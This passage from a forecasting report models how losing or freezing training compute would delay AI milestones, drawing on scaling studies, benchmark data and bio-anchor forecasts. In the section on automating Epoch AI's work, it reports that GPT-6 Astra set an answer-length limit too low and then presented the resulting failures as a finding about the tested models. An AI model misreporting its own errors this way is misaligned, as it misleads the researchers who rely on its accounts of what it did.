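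Despite the dispute, the two sides ended up with similar views. The critic agreed that 3× a year is too low for catch-up progress and forecast that the compute needed to reach one particular score would fall 13-fold over the next year. The analyst forecast a 20-fold fall, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

A follower only has to match a level that someone else has already reached, so the denominator of L / r should use the catch-up rate instead of frontier software progress. The follower's own compute still grows 5× a year. The table compares the results, using the tenfold gap and the 14-fold gap between Horinger and Colossus 2.

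| Source of software gains | OOMs a year with compute at 5× | Lag for a 10× gap | Lag for a 14× gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own research, fully following compute | 0.70 | 17 months | 20 months |
| Frontier progress at 3× | 1.18 | 10 months | 12 months |
| Frontier progress at 10× | 1.70 | 7 months | 8 months |
| Catch-up progress at 16× | 1.90 | 6 months | 7 months |
| Catch-up progress at 60× | 2.48 | 5 months | 6 months |

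The bottom two rows come closest to the measured lags, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. The catch-up estimate relies partly on low-compute records set by Chinese open-weight models, and the lag measurements include models from the same developers. The top row, which assumes that a developer depends entirely on its own experiments, is clearly wrong for followers. It implies a lag of about a year and a half, which is longer than any measured for the leading open models.

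### Losing compute alone and losing it together

These lags suggest that a single developer that loses 90% of its compute, while its rivals keep theirs, would settle about half a year behind them. This estimate assumes it can still use the rivals' models and read about their methods. If it had been the leader, the world would reach the next milestone with even less delay, because the runner-up would reach it first.

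Leading developers can make copying harder. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the lag of Chinese models might grow from 3–6 months to as much as nine. Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation, and the US government had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. Zhipu had reportedly postponed releases because it could get fewer advanced chips. A nine-month lag would fit the formula's estimate of 7 to 10 months for a developer that can't copy, but because access to chips and models shrank together, it would be unclear how much each had contributed to the longer lag.

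We can learn very little from the lag about a shortfall that affects every developer. Suppose a leader and a follower both lose 90% of their compute on the same day, and both then resume growing at the old rate. The measured lag stays at about six months. Yet both companies reach each milestone later than they would have without the loss, the leader by about 10 months if its software keeps improving 3× a year. The lag doesn't capture this delay because it only compares the developers with each other.

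The leader cannot progress at the catch-up rate either, because it has no stronger model to learn from. It advances at the rate of frontier software progress, which probably slows if the leader's experiments also shrink. Applying the catch-up rate to the whole industry causes a small error for a one-off loss of compute but a large one for a freeze. With a shortfall of one OOM and no further growth in compute, software progress at catch-up rates of 16× to 60× a year would make up the loss in 7 to 10 months. At frontier rates of 3× to 10×, it would take one to two years, even if the freeze did not slow research.

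## Capabilities that appear only past a threshold

Half a year is an average lag over many tests, and a poor guide to an ability that smaller models lack. If an ability needs a certain amount of compute, a developer just short of that amount seems to get none of it. The delay from a shortfall then depends on what the threshold is. It may be a steep rise in a test score, the gap between one released model and the next, a compute requirement that nobody knows, or a method that nobody has invented.

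### Steep scores

A benchmark score usually follows an S-curve when plotted against the logarithm of training compute. It stays near the level of guessing, climbs, then flattens near the maximum score. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) reports that such curves describe the best scores open-weight models reach at each level of compute, and that they carried over well to the next generation of models on four benchmarks. Ho and colleagues attribute the steepness of the climb to how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If the tasks are about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of them, so the score climbs steeply.

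ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, is a steep benchmark. A developer with a tenth of its expected training compute loses about 9 ECI points, judging by the Llama families. The table applies the ECI formula to that loss.

| ECI on the baseline | ARC-AGI score on the baseline | Score with one OOM less | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 1% | 0.2% | 1 |
| 136 | 12% | 2% | 10 |
| 150 | 72% | 28% | 44 |
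| 165 | 98% | 90% | 8 |
| 175 | 100% | 99% | 1 |

The same loss produces a gap of 44 percentage points or 1, depending on the date of the comparison, but the delay is the same in every row. At 14 index points a year, the developer takes just under 8 months to make up the loss, so it reaches both 12% and 72% that much later.

Converting a drop in score into months of delay therefore requires knowing the benchmark's slope. On WeirdML, which is less steep, the same delay lowers the score of a developer due to reach ECI 150 by 18 points instead of 44.

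### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the trend from small models. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction until training compute reached about 2×10^22 FLOP, when their scores jumped. The paper's thresholds range from 9×10^19 FLOP, for a technique that helps with adding eight-digit numbers, to 2.5×10^24 FLOP, for a test of word meanings.

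Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the scoring. If a model has to get every token of an answer right, and its chance of error on each token is independent, then

chance of a fully correct answer = e^(−n × loss)

where n is the number of tokens in the answer and loss is the model's average prediction error per token. In the next table, each tenfold increase in compute halves the loss. The numbers are invented, but scaling laws have this shape.

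| Training compute | Loss per token | One token correct | All ten tokens correct | Wrong tokens out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% | 5.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 67% | 2% | 3.3 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 82% | 14% | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 37% | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 | 95% | 61% | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls from the start, but counting only fully correct answers makes the ability seem to appear suddenly after about two OOMs.

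Schaeffer and colleagues found that two all-or-nothing metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities identified in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jumps turned into smooth improvement. With more test questions, even the small models beat guessing on the strict metric.

Scoring doesn't explain every sudden jump in capability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) describes two exam-style benchmarks on which performance rose sharply once pre-training loss fell below a certain level, even under continuous metrics. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, concludes that metrics account for some jumps and that others are real.

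Recent experiments suggest that chance determines when some of the real jumps happen. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, re-randomised the last layers of two Qwen2.5 models 80 times each and continued training them on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 10% of the mix, the copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned the multiple-choice format, and the other did at least as well as guessing. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model learned the format. The split remained under a continuous measure of error.

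*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar jumps during training. The study used five sizes of the Pythia language model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starting points for each. On a task of continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability for the right answer stayed tiny and then rose sharply between two saved checkpoints. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some smaller models never did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. Copying a few attention patterns (which record how much weight the model gives each part of the text) from the checkpoint just after the jump into the one just before it gave the earlier checkpoint most of the ability.

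The L / r rule holds for a curve of any shape, including one with a real jump at a fixed level of effective compute, but such a jump makes it harder to know how far away the milestone is.

If chance affects whether a training run produces a skill, the skill has no single compute threshold. For example, if a run at the planned size has a 90% chance of producing the skill and a run a tenth as large has a 50% chance, losing an OOM of compute lowers the developer's chance of getting the skill on schedule from 90% to 50%. The date on which a run has a given chance of success is still delayed by L / r.

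These random jumps have only been shown in models far smaller than today's, because repeating a large training run dozens of times costs too much. They should also matter less for broad milestones such as a time horizon, which averages over more than a hundred tasks, so that jumps in separate skills tend to even out.

### Models arrive in steps

A developer's effective compute grows continuously, but customers get new models only on particular dates. Suppose the developer releases a model every six months, each using all the effective compute available by then. A milestone arrives with the first release that meets the milestone's compute requirement.

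With compute growing by 1.18 OOMs a year, a developer that loses 37% of its compute, or 0.2 OOM, clears every requirement two months late. If it would otherwise have cleared the requirement more than two months before a release date, it still makes that release and the milestone isn't delayed. Otherwise it misses the release and has to wait six months for the next one. The chance of missing is one in three if the milestone is equally likely to fall anywhere in the release cycle, so the average delay is still two months. A tenfold loss of compute delays the milestone by a year about 70% of the time and by six months otherwise, which averages to the usual 10 months.

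Longer gaps between model generations make a delay less likely but longer. The early GPT generations were about two OOMs of training compute apart, a gap that takes 2.9 years to cover if compute grows 5× a year. With gaps of that length, a two-month shortfall would cause no delay in about 94% of cases and a delay of almost three years in the other 6%.

Word in Context, a test of word meanings reported by Wei and colleagues, is close to an example of a capability that appears only past a threshold. GPT-3, trained with 3×10^23 FLOP in 2020, did no better than guessing. In 2022, only the largest version of Google's PaLM, trained with 2.5×10^24 FLOP, beat guessing. A tenfold shortfall would have left Google with a model about the size of PaLM's 62-billion-parameter version, and the ability would not have appeared until the next big run.

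Steps between leading models are smaller now. OpenAI released at least four leading models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so the average gap was at most a little over four months. But some of these probably came from further training of an existing model, and a milestone that needs a much larger pre-training run would still have to wait for that run.

A developer with 37% less compute can also train the model it planned and release it later. A three-month training run would take 4.8 months at the same size, a delay of about 1.8 months, which is close to the two months from the formula. A run already near the practical limit of about nine months can't be extended as much.

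### A requirement nobody knows

For most important milestones, nobody knows how much compute is enough. A forecaster can use a range of possible requirements instead of one number, and then express the delay as a change in the probability of reaching the milestone by a given date.

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train *transformative AI* with the methods of 2020. Transformative AI means AI with an impact comparable to that of the industrial revolution. In this report's terms, her estimate is a requirement for effective compute. She based her guesses on biology and weighted each one.

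| Basis for the estimate | Weight |
|---|---|
| Computation in one human brain over a childhood | 5% |
| A brain-scale network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| A brain-scale network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 30% |
| A brain-scale network that learns from tasks lasting months or years | 15% |
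| Computation in the nervous systems of all our animal ancestors | 10% |
| More than any of these | 10% |

The three brain-scale estimates have medians between about 10^31 and 10^38 FLOP, depending on the length of the tasks. The evolutionary estimate is about 10^41 FLOP, which comes from multiplying roughly 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP per second. Cotra ruled out anything below 10^23 FLOP, the compute used to train DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program AlphaStar, and gave less weight to values up to 10^27. She reasoned that if so little were enough, some company would probably have built the system already.

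A simpler spread shows how this works with a shortfall. Suppose the requirement is equally likely to be anywhere in the next 6 OOMs of effective compute. Each OOM holds a sixth of the probability, so

chance of reaching the milestone within t years = r × t / 6

up to a maximum of 100%. In the table, software improves 3× a year throughout.

| Compute | Chance within 3 years | Chance within 5 years | Even odds after |
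|---|---|---|---|
| Grows 5× a year | 59% | 98% | 2.6 years |
| One-off tenfold loss, then grows 5× a year | 42% | 81% | 3.4 years |
| Grows 2× a year | 39% | 65% | 3.9 years |
| Frozen | 24% | 40% | 6.3 years |

The chance that the milestone arrives in any given year is r / 6, or 20% on the old trend and 8% in a freeze. The one-off loss lowers the chance that it has arrived by a given date by 17 percentage points, until the baseline has covered all 6 OOMs. A freeze could delay the milestone by anything from almost nothing to 7.5 years, depending on where the requirement is, with an average delay of 3.7 years. If half of software progress follows compute, the chance of reaching the milestone within three years in a freeze falls to 12%.

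A wider spread makes all these chances smaller. If the requirement could be anywhere in the next 12 OOMs, the chance of reaching it within three years is 29% on trend and 12% in a freeze.

The spread also narrows as developers pass through it, because each level that fails to produce the milestone is ruled out. After three years on trend without success, only 2.5 of the 6 OOMs are left, and the chance of reaching the milestone in the following year is 48%. After three years of a freeze, 4.6 OOMs are left and the chance is 10%. A freeze therefore delays the milestone and leaves forecasters less certain about how far away it is.

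According to Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the growth rate of effective compute mattered more to Cotra's forecast than the anchors did. Her median date was in the 2050s. She expected effective compute to grow 3.6× a year, but it grew 10.7×, mostly because software improved about 200% a year rather than 30%. The retrospective also reports that keeping only the most plausible anchor, a human brain with tasks lasting hours to days, would barely change the model's estimates.

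Tom Davidson's 2023 update of the model made a similar growth assumption and had a median of 2043, 23 years after 2020. If growth is 10.7× a year instead of 3.6× (1.03 OOMs instead of 0.56), multiplying the whole wait by g / r gives a rough check. The wait falls to about 12.4 years, which gives 2032. John Crox's full recalculation gave 2030.

### A missing method

All of these calculations assume that enough compute would eventually work. With some methods it may not, because the score levels off below the target. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits the pass rate in reinforcement learning with an S-curve that approaches a ceiling. In a simple version,

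score = floor + (ceiling − floor) × C / (C + h)

where h is the compute at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling.

Suppose an S-curve has a floor of 20% and a ceiling of 80%, and a developer is at its midpoint, with a score of 50%. A straight line with the same slope at that point rises about 35 points per OOM and stays within half a point of the S-curve between half and twice the current compute. The straight line reaches a milestone of 85% after one more OOM, but the S-curve reaches only 75% after one OOM and 79% after two, and it never reaches 85%.

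*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this problem in real training runs. Curves with and without a ceiling both fitted the data well, and which one better matched later evaluations depended on the run and the benchmark. So a developer may be unable to tell from its own results whether L / r applies.

ARC-AGI is the best-known benchmark on which progress depended on a new method. Base language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC-AGI scores stayed around 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). A tenfold compute shortfall in those years would have barely changed the best score. Then developers began letting models adapt or reason at length on each puzzle at run time, and OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in December 2024 (*The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, 2026). *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that base models without such reasoning still did poorly on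 the first version in March 2026. Some of the benchmark's steep slope on the ECI scale probably reflects this change of method, so the 44-point loss in the earlier table may overstate the effect of compute alone.

It is hard to tell in advance whether a capability needs a new method or only more compute. When GPT-3 failed Word in Context, its developers suspected its design or its training objective, and suggested training a similar-sized model that reads text in both directions. PaLM succeeded without such a change, mostly by being larger. On ARC-AGI, however, four OOMs of extra compute were not enough. If a continuous measure improves steadily as models grow, more compute will probably produce the capability, though Wei and colleagues found that such improvement didn't let them predict the scale at which the jump would come.

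Cotra put the chance that none of her anchors would suffice at about 10%, and thought 25% defensible. She assumed that in that case there would be no transformative AI this century. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, objected that before then people would find a new paradigm that "algorithmic progress" couldn't capture. Astral Codex Ten judges that no such shift had happened by 2026, and that run-time reasoning, which arrived in 2024, was too small a change to count. That seems right for broad measures, where reasoning models mostly show up as faster progress, but not for ARC-AGI.

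If a milestone requires a method that hasn't been found yet, a compute shortfall delays it only by slowing the research that would find the method. Suppose finding the method takes two years of research at today's speed, and research speed is proportional to experiment compute to the power 0.4. In the baseline, experiment compute grows 5× a year, which speeds up research, so the discovery takes less than two years.

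| Experiment compute | Time to find the method | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grows 5× a year | 1.3 years | none |
| Frozen | 2.0 years | 0.7 years |
| One-off tenfold loss, then grows 5× a year | 2.2 years | 1.0 years |
| One-off tenfold loss, then frozen | 5.0 years | 3.7 years |

These delays don't depend on training compute or on r. The estimates assume that a discovery takes a fixed amount of work, but in practice luck plays a large part and another company may make the discovery first. If only one developer has lost compute, it can then copy that company's method.

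A compute shortfall can also hide methods that help only at scale, and Wei and colleagues give two examples. Asking a model to write out its reasoning step by step beat ordinary prompting only at about 10^23 FLOP of training compute. Training models to follow instructions improved their performance on new tasks at 10^23 FLOP but worsened it at 7×10^21 FLOP or below, although another team soon got the method to work in smaller models of a different design.

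## Tasks that gain unequally from compute

The single-index formula, L / r, gives every capability the same delay after a one-off loss of compute, which is right only if larger training runs and better methods help every task in the same proportion. But remembering obscure facts may depend mostly on model size, and operating a web browser mostly on good tools and practice data. A tenfold cut in compute would then delay fact recall much more than browser use.

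### One weight for compute and one for software

The simplest way to allow for this is to give each task its own index,

S = w × log10(C) + v × log10(A)

C is training compute and A is software efficiency, as before. The weight w is how much the task gains from an extra OOM of compute, and v is how much it gains from an OOM of software progress. A milestone is a fixed value of S. If a developer loses L OOMs of training compute, S falls by w × L, and it then climbs back at the rate at which compute and software together raise it. So

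delay = wL / (w × compute growth + v × software growth)

L here counts only the missing training compute. If w and v are equal, they cancel and leave the single-index formula.

The table assumes that compute grows 0.7 OOM a year and software grows 1.0 OOM (10×) a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess for software. It shows the delay from a one-off tenfold loss of compute, and the delay to a milestone due in two years if compute were frozen today. Software continues on schedule in both cases.

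| Task | w | v | Delay from a one-off 10× loss | Delay from a freeze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 1 | 1 | 1 / 1.7 years = 7 months | 1.4 years |
| Software barely helps | 1 | 0.2 | 1 / 0.9 years = 13 months | 7 years |
| Compute barely helps | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 / 1.21 years = 3 months | 0.4 years |

Delays vary much more between tasks under the freeze than under the one-off loss. A task that software barely helps normally gains 0.9 a year but only 0.2 a year during a freeze, so a two-year wait becomes nine years.

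Only the ratio of the two weights affects the delay, because halving both would halve the setback and the speed of recovery. A one-off tenfold loss of compute can delay a task by anywhere from zero, if compute doesn't help with it at all, to 17 months, if software doesn't help. Tasks on which AI improves slowly therefore aren't necessarily delayed longer than tasks on which it improves quickly.

### Growth rates in different domains

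METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) is the broadest comparison of progress on different kinds of task. METR took published benchmark scores, estimated how long the tasks take a person, and calculated the time horizon of the best models in each domain.

| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, maths contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
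| Operating a computer through its screen or a browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | similar |
| Tesla's self-driving system | not comparable, because METR used another method | about 20 months |

Self-driving's slower growth suggests that the task has different weights, but it doesn't show how much of the progress came from compute. A doubling every 20 months is 0.18 OOM a year, compared with 0.90 for a doubling every 4 months. If Tesla's compute and software had grown at the rates in the example, 0.18 OOM a year could come from equal weights of 0.11 on compute and software, which would give the usual delay of 7 months. It could also come from compute alone, with a weight of 0.26 and a delay of 17 months, or from software alone, with no delay.

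Computer use was about two years behind coding and improving at a similar rate. If its weights are also similar, a one-off loss delays it by the same 7 months as coding, but a freeze delays it by more because its milestones are further away. With equal weights, a freeze would delay a coding milestone due in one year by 0.7 years and the matching computer-use milestone, due in three years, by 2.1 years.

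Some evidence suggests that software has mattered a lot for computer use. OSWorld is a benchmark in which a model operates a desktop computer. Its creators traced 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which seems like something better tools and training data could fix. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an online post, noted that people succeeded at about 73% of OSWorld tasks in a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems of the time managed a little over 40%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6% on the newer OSWorld 2.0, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the time per task fell from roughly 75 minutes to 40. Scores on the two versions of the benchmark aren't comparable, and the later scores are the developer's own.

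METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy. OSWorld was its only domain with very short horizons, and METR had only overall scores for it, so it had to assume how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For video understanding, length hardly predicts difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. A time horizon means little there, so a forecaster would have to date a milestone by some other measure.

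### Comparing models of different sizes

Estimating w requires varying compute while holding methods fixed. The distilled copies of DeepSeek's R1 come fairly close, although they vary in size rather than in training compute. The smallest copy, which has about a twenty-fifth as many parameters as R1 uses at a time, lost much more of R1's score on GPQA Diamond than on the MATH benchmark. GPQA requires specialist knowledge, which a model has to store in its parameters, so one would expect a small model to do worse on it.

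The raw scores exaggerate the difference, though, because a model can get a quarter of GPQA right by guessing and R1's score on MATH is close to the maximum. After allowing for guessing, the odds of a correct answer fell about 12-fold on GPQA and 7-fold on MATH. On a logarithmic scale, the drop on GPQA is about 1.3 times the drop on MATH. If w is 1 for MATH and 1.3 for GPQA, and v is 1 for both, a tenfold loss of compute causes a delay of 7 months on MATH and 8 on GPQA. A test of pure recall would probably show a larger gap, since GPQA also involves reasoning, but these figures give little support to a gap as large as 3 months versus 13.

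ARC-AGI is a more extreme case in the other direction. The best scores barely changed while base models grew 10,000-fold, so w was close to zero until researchers introduced new methods.

Hacking skill offers an indirect test, because developers with less compute would trail further behind in it if it depended more on compute than other abilities do. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in October the best open-weight model matched the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on cybersecurity. That lag is somewhat longer than most estimates for general ability, but the difference could easily be due to measurement.

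### The common factor across benchmarks

The best argument for equal weights is that scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. Epoch AI can summarise 41 benchmarks with one number per model and still predict individual scores reasonably well. Whitfill and colleagues used a single compute slope for all their benchmarks, and it also fitted closely. If some of those benchmarks had gained three times as much from compute as others, a shared slope would probably have fitted much worse.

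The correlation between benchmarks is weaker evidence than the shared slope. Compute and software efficiency have both grown steadily for years, so newer frontier models usually have more of both. If every model lay exactly on that trend, all benchmarks would rise together, regardless of how much each depended on compute relative to software efficiency.

Models that are off the trend are more informative. An old, large model might have two OOMs more compute and two OOMs less software efficiency than a new, small one. An equal-weight index would rate them the same. On a task that software barely helps, the old model would be ahead by 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 OOMs' worth of compute. On a task that compute barely helps, it would be behind by 2 − 0.6 = 1.4 OOMs' worth of software. The ECI includes many small models, so large reversals of this kind should show up as bad predictions. Its single number predicts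 scores well enough to suggest that the weights don't differ hugely across the benchmarks in the index. But most of those benchmarks test text, code or mathematics, so this is weak evidence about driving or nursing.

Leading models perform better in some subjects than in others. Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on an index built from maths benchmarks and 164 on one built from software engineering benchmarks, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. At 14 points a year, Astra's six-point gap equals about five months of progress. Because the two developers' models rank differently in the two subjects, the gap more likely reflects what each developer chose to train for than unequal gains from compute.

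In the formula, A also differs by task, because a developer that buys thousands of programming problems raises software efficiency for programming and not for much else. Gains from one release to the next can be very uneven across tasks. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1, while its score on a coding benchmark rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. The odds of success rose almost fivefold for robot control and 1.8-fold for coding. Anthropic says the robot skill extends to tasks it never explicitly trained the model to do, so even knowing what a developer intended may not be enough to predict which tasks gain most. A developer that has lost compute would probably concentrate its remaining effort on the tasks that earn money, which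 would make the delays more unequal than the weights alone imply.

### Milestones that need several tasks

Many of the milestones people care about require a range of abilities. An AI can replace an accountant only when it can do everything the accountant does, so the date depends on the last ability it acquires. METR argues that the dates for automating AI research or the wider economy will likewise probably depend on progress in the last skills AI acquires. Its data include few domains in which AI is far behind, so METR can't tell whether AI will catch up in such domains or stagnate.

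The next table describes a hypothetical analyst's job with three parts, using the weights and growth rates from the earlier example. Its figures are years from today.

| Part of the job | Old trend | After a one-off 10× loss | Compute freeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling specialist facts (software barely helps) | 1.8 | 2.9 | 8.1 |
| Writing the analysis (equal weights) | 2.0 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Operating office software (compute barely helps) | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
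| Whole job | 2.1 | 2.9 | 8.1 |

The one-off loss delays the whole job by 10 months, although it delays the parts by only 8 months on average. The freeze delays the whole job by 6 years and the parts by 2.7 years on average. Recalling facts was the first ability due on the old trend but becomes the last to arrive, so a forecaster who looked only at today's hardest task would also get the delay wrong.

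An average index doesn't always understate the delay. If operating office software were due in 4 years instead of 2.1, it would still be the last ability to arrive after the one-off loss, and the whole job would be delayed by only 3 months. In general, a bundle of abilities is delayed at least as long as the ability that was due last on the old trend, and at most as long as the most delayed ability. A bigger shortfall makes it more likely that a compute-dependent ability arrives last, in which case the average understates the delay.

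Some components may not depend on AI progress at all. If a licensing rule keeps human accountants in place until 2032, losing some compute in 2027 may not delay their replacement. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a blog post from November 2026, describes the newest models as "almost" as good as most human experts at intellectual work on a computer. It excludes most jobs because they also involve tasks other than using a computer.

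The last component matters less if the milestone allows people to keep doing part of the work. Suppose the milestone is a fivefold speed-up of research, and AI does its share of the work in almost no time. AI then needs to take over 80% of the work, since the remaining 20% would take people a fifth of the original time. Automation of the hardest fifth of the tasks can be delayed by years without delaying the milestone. The AI Futures Project's automated coder milestone is more demanding because it requires a company to do without human coders altogether.

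Forecasters have little data on the components of automated AI research, the milestone they discuss most. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) observes that experts usually extend trends in things that are easy to measure, rather than in how close AI is to doing AI research. The post proposes a new way to track the automation of AI research; O\*NET is a US database that breaks occupations down into tasks. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* finds that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is insufficient to forecast automated AI research, and that the public depends on companies' patchy and voluntary disclosures. Without separate trends for the components, nobody can say which one will be last or estimate its weights.

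### Benchmarks and real work

A benchmark may measure only part of the practical milestone it stands for. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this gap in *We tried to automate Epoch* by giving six models tasks that staff at their own organisation, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the results against the standard they expect of an employee, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. The highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

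Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automation. The items the models passed may be the easy ones, and a person would still have had to reject or revise every piece of work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that requires judgement.

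An employee's work on each task has to meet every requirement on a list, so here too, the last requirement that AI meets determines when it can do the task. Fable 5.1 has already reached that point with basic charts. It could usually produce an acceptable one in one try, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November, and again no model reached the employee standard. On the day Epoch AI published that report, OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with strong scores on professional-work benchmarks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports the company's claims, including that Astra passed legal assignments at more than twice the rate of Fable 5.2. Both results can be true, since a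 model can improve a great deal on a test of work and still fall short of what an employer would accept.

AI agents are similarly far from practical use on freelance projects, but they are improving faster. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real paid projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare the results with a professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

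METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real tasks in the same field, but doesn't know whether the difference is a constant factor or a difference in growth rates. The effect on a delay depends on which it is. Suppose it is a constant factor, and real work needs a time horizon ten times longer than the benchmark suggests. At one doubling every four months, the practical milestone comes 13 months after the benchmark one. A one-off loss of compute delays both milestones by 7 months. A freeze delays the practical milestone by 9 months more than the benchmark one, because it also stretches those 13 months by 70%.

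If the growth rates differ, the weights may differ too, and even a one-off loss could delay the two milestones by different amounts. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. Work that a computer can't grade gains less from that kind of training, so in the formula real work has a smaller v and a longer delay. If v were 0.2 for the practical milestone and 1 for the benchmark, a tenfold loss would delay the benchmark by 7 months and the practical milestone by 13.

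The freelance results are some evidence against a v that low. But the Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks, so part of the rise probably came from software alone. Developers might also find that real work mostly needs better access to a company's files and habits, which takes little training compute. Nobody has run models of different sizes, trained with the same methods, on a set of real jobs. That experiment would show how much w differs between the benchmark and real work.
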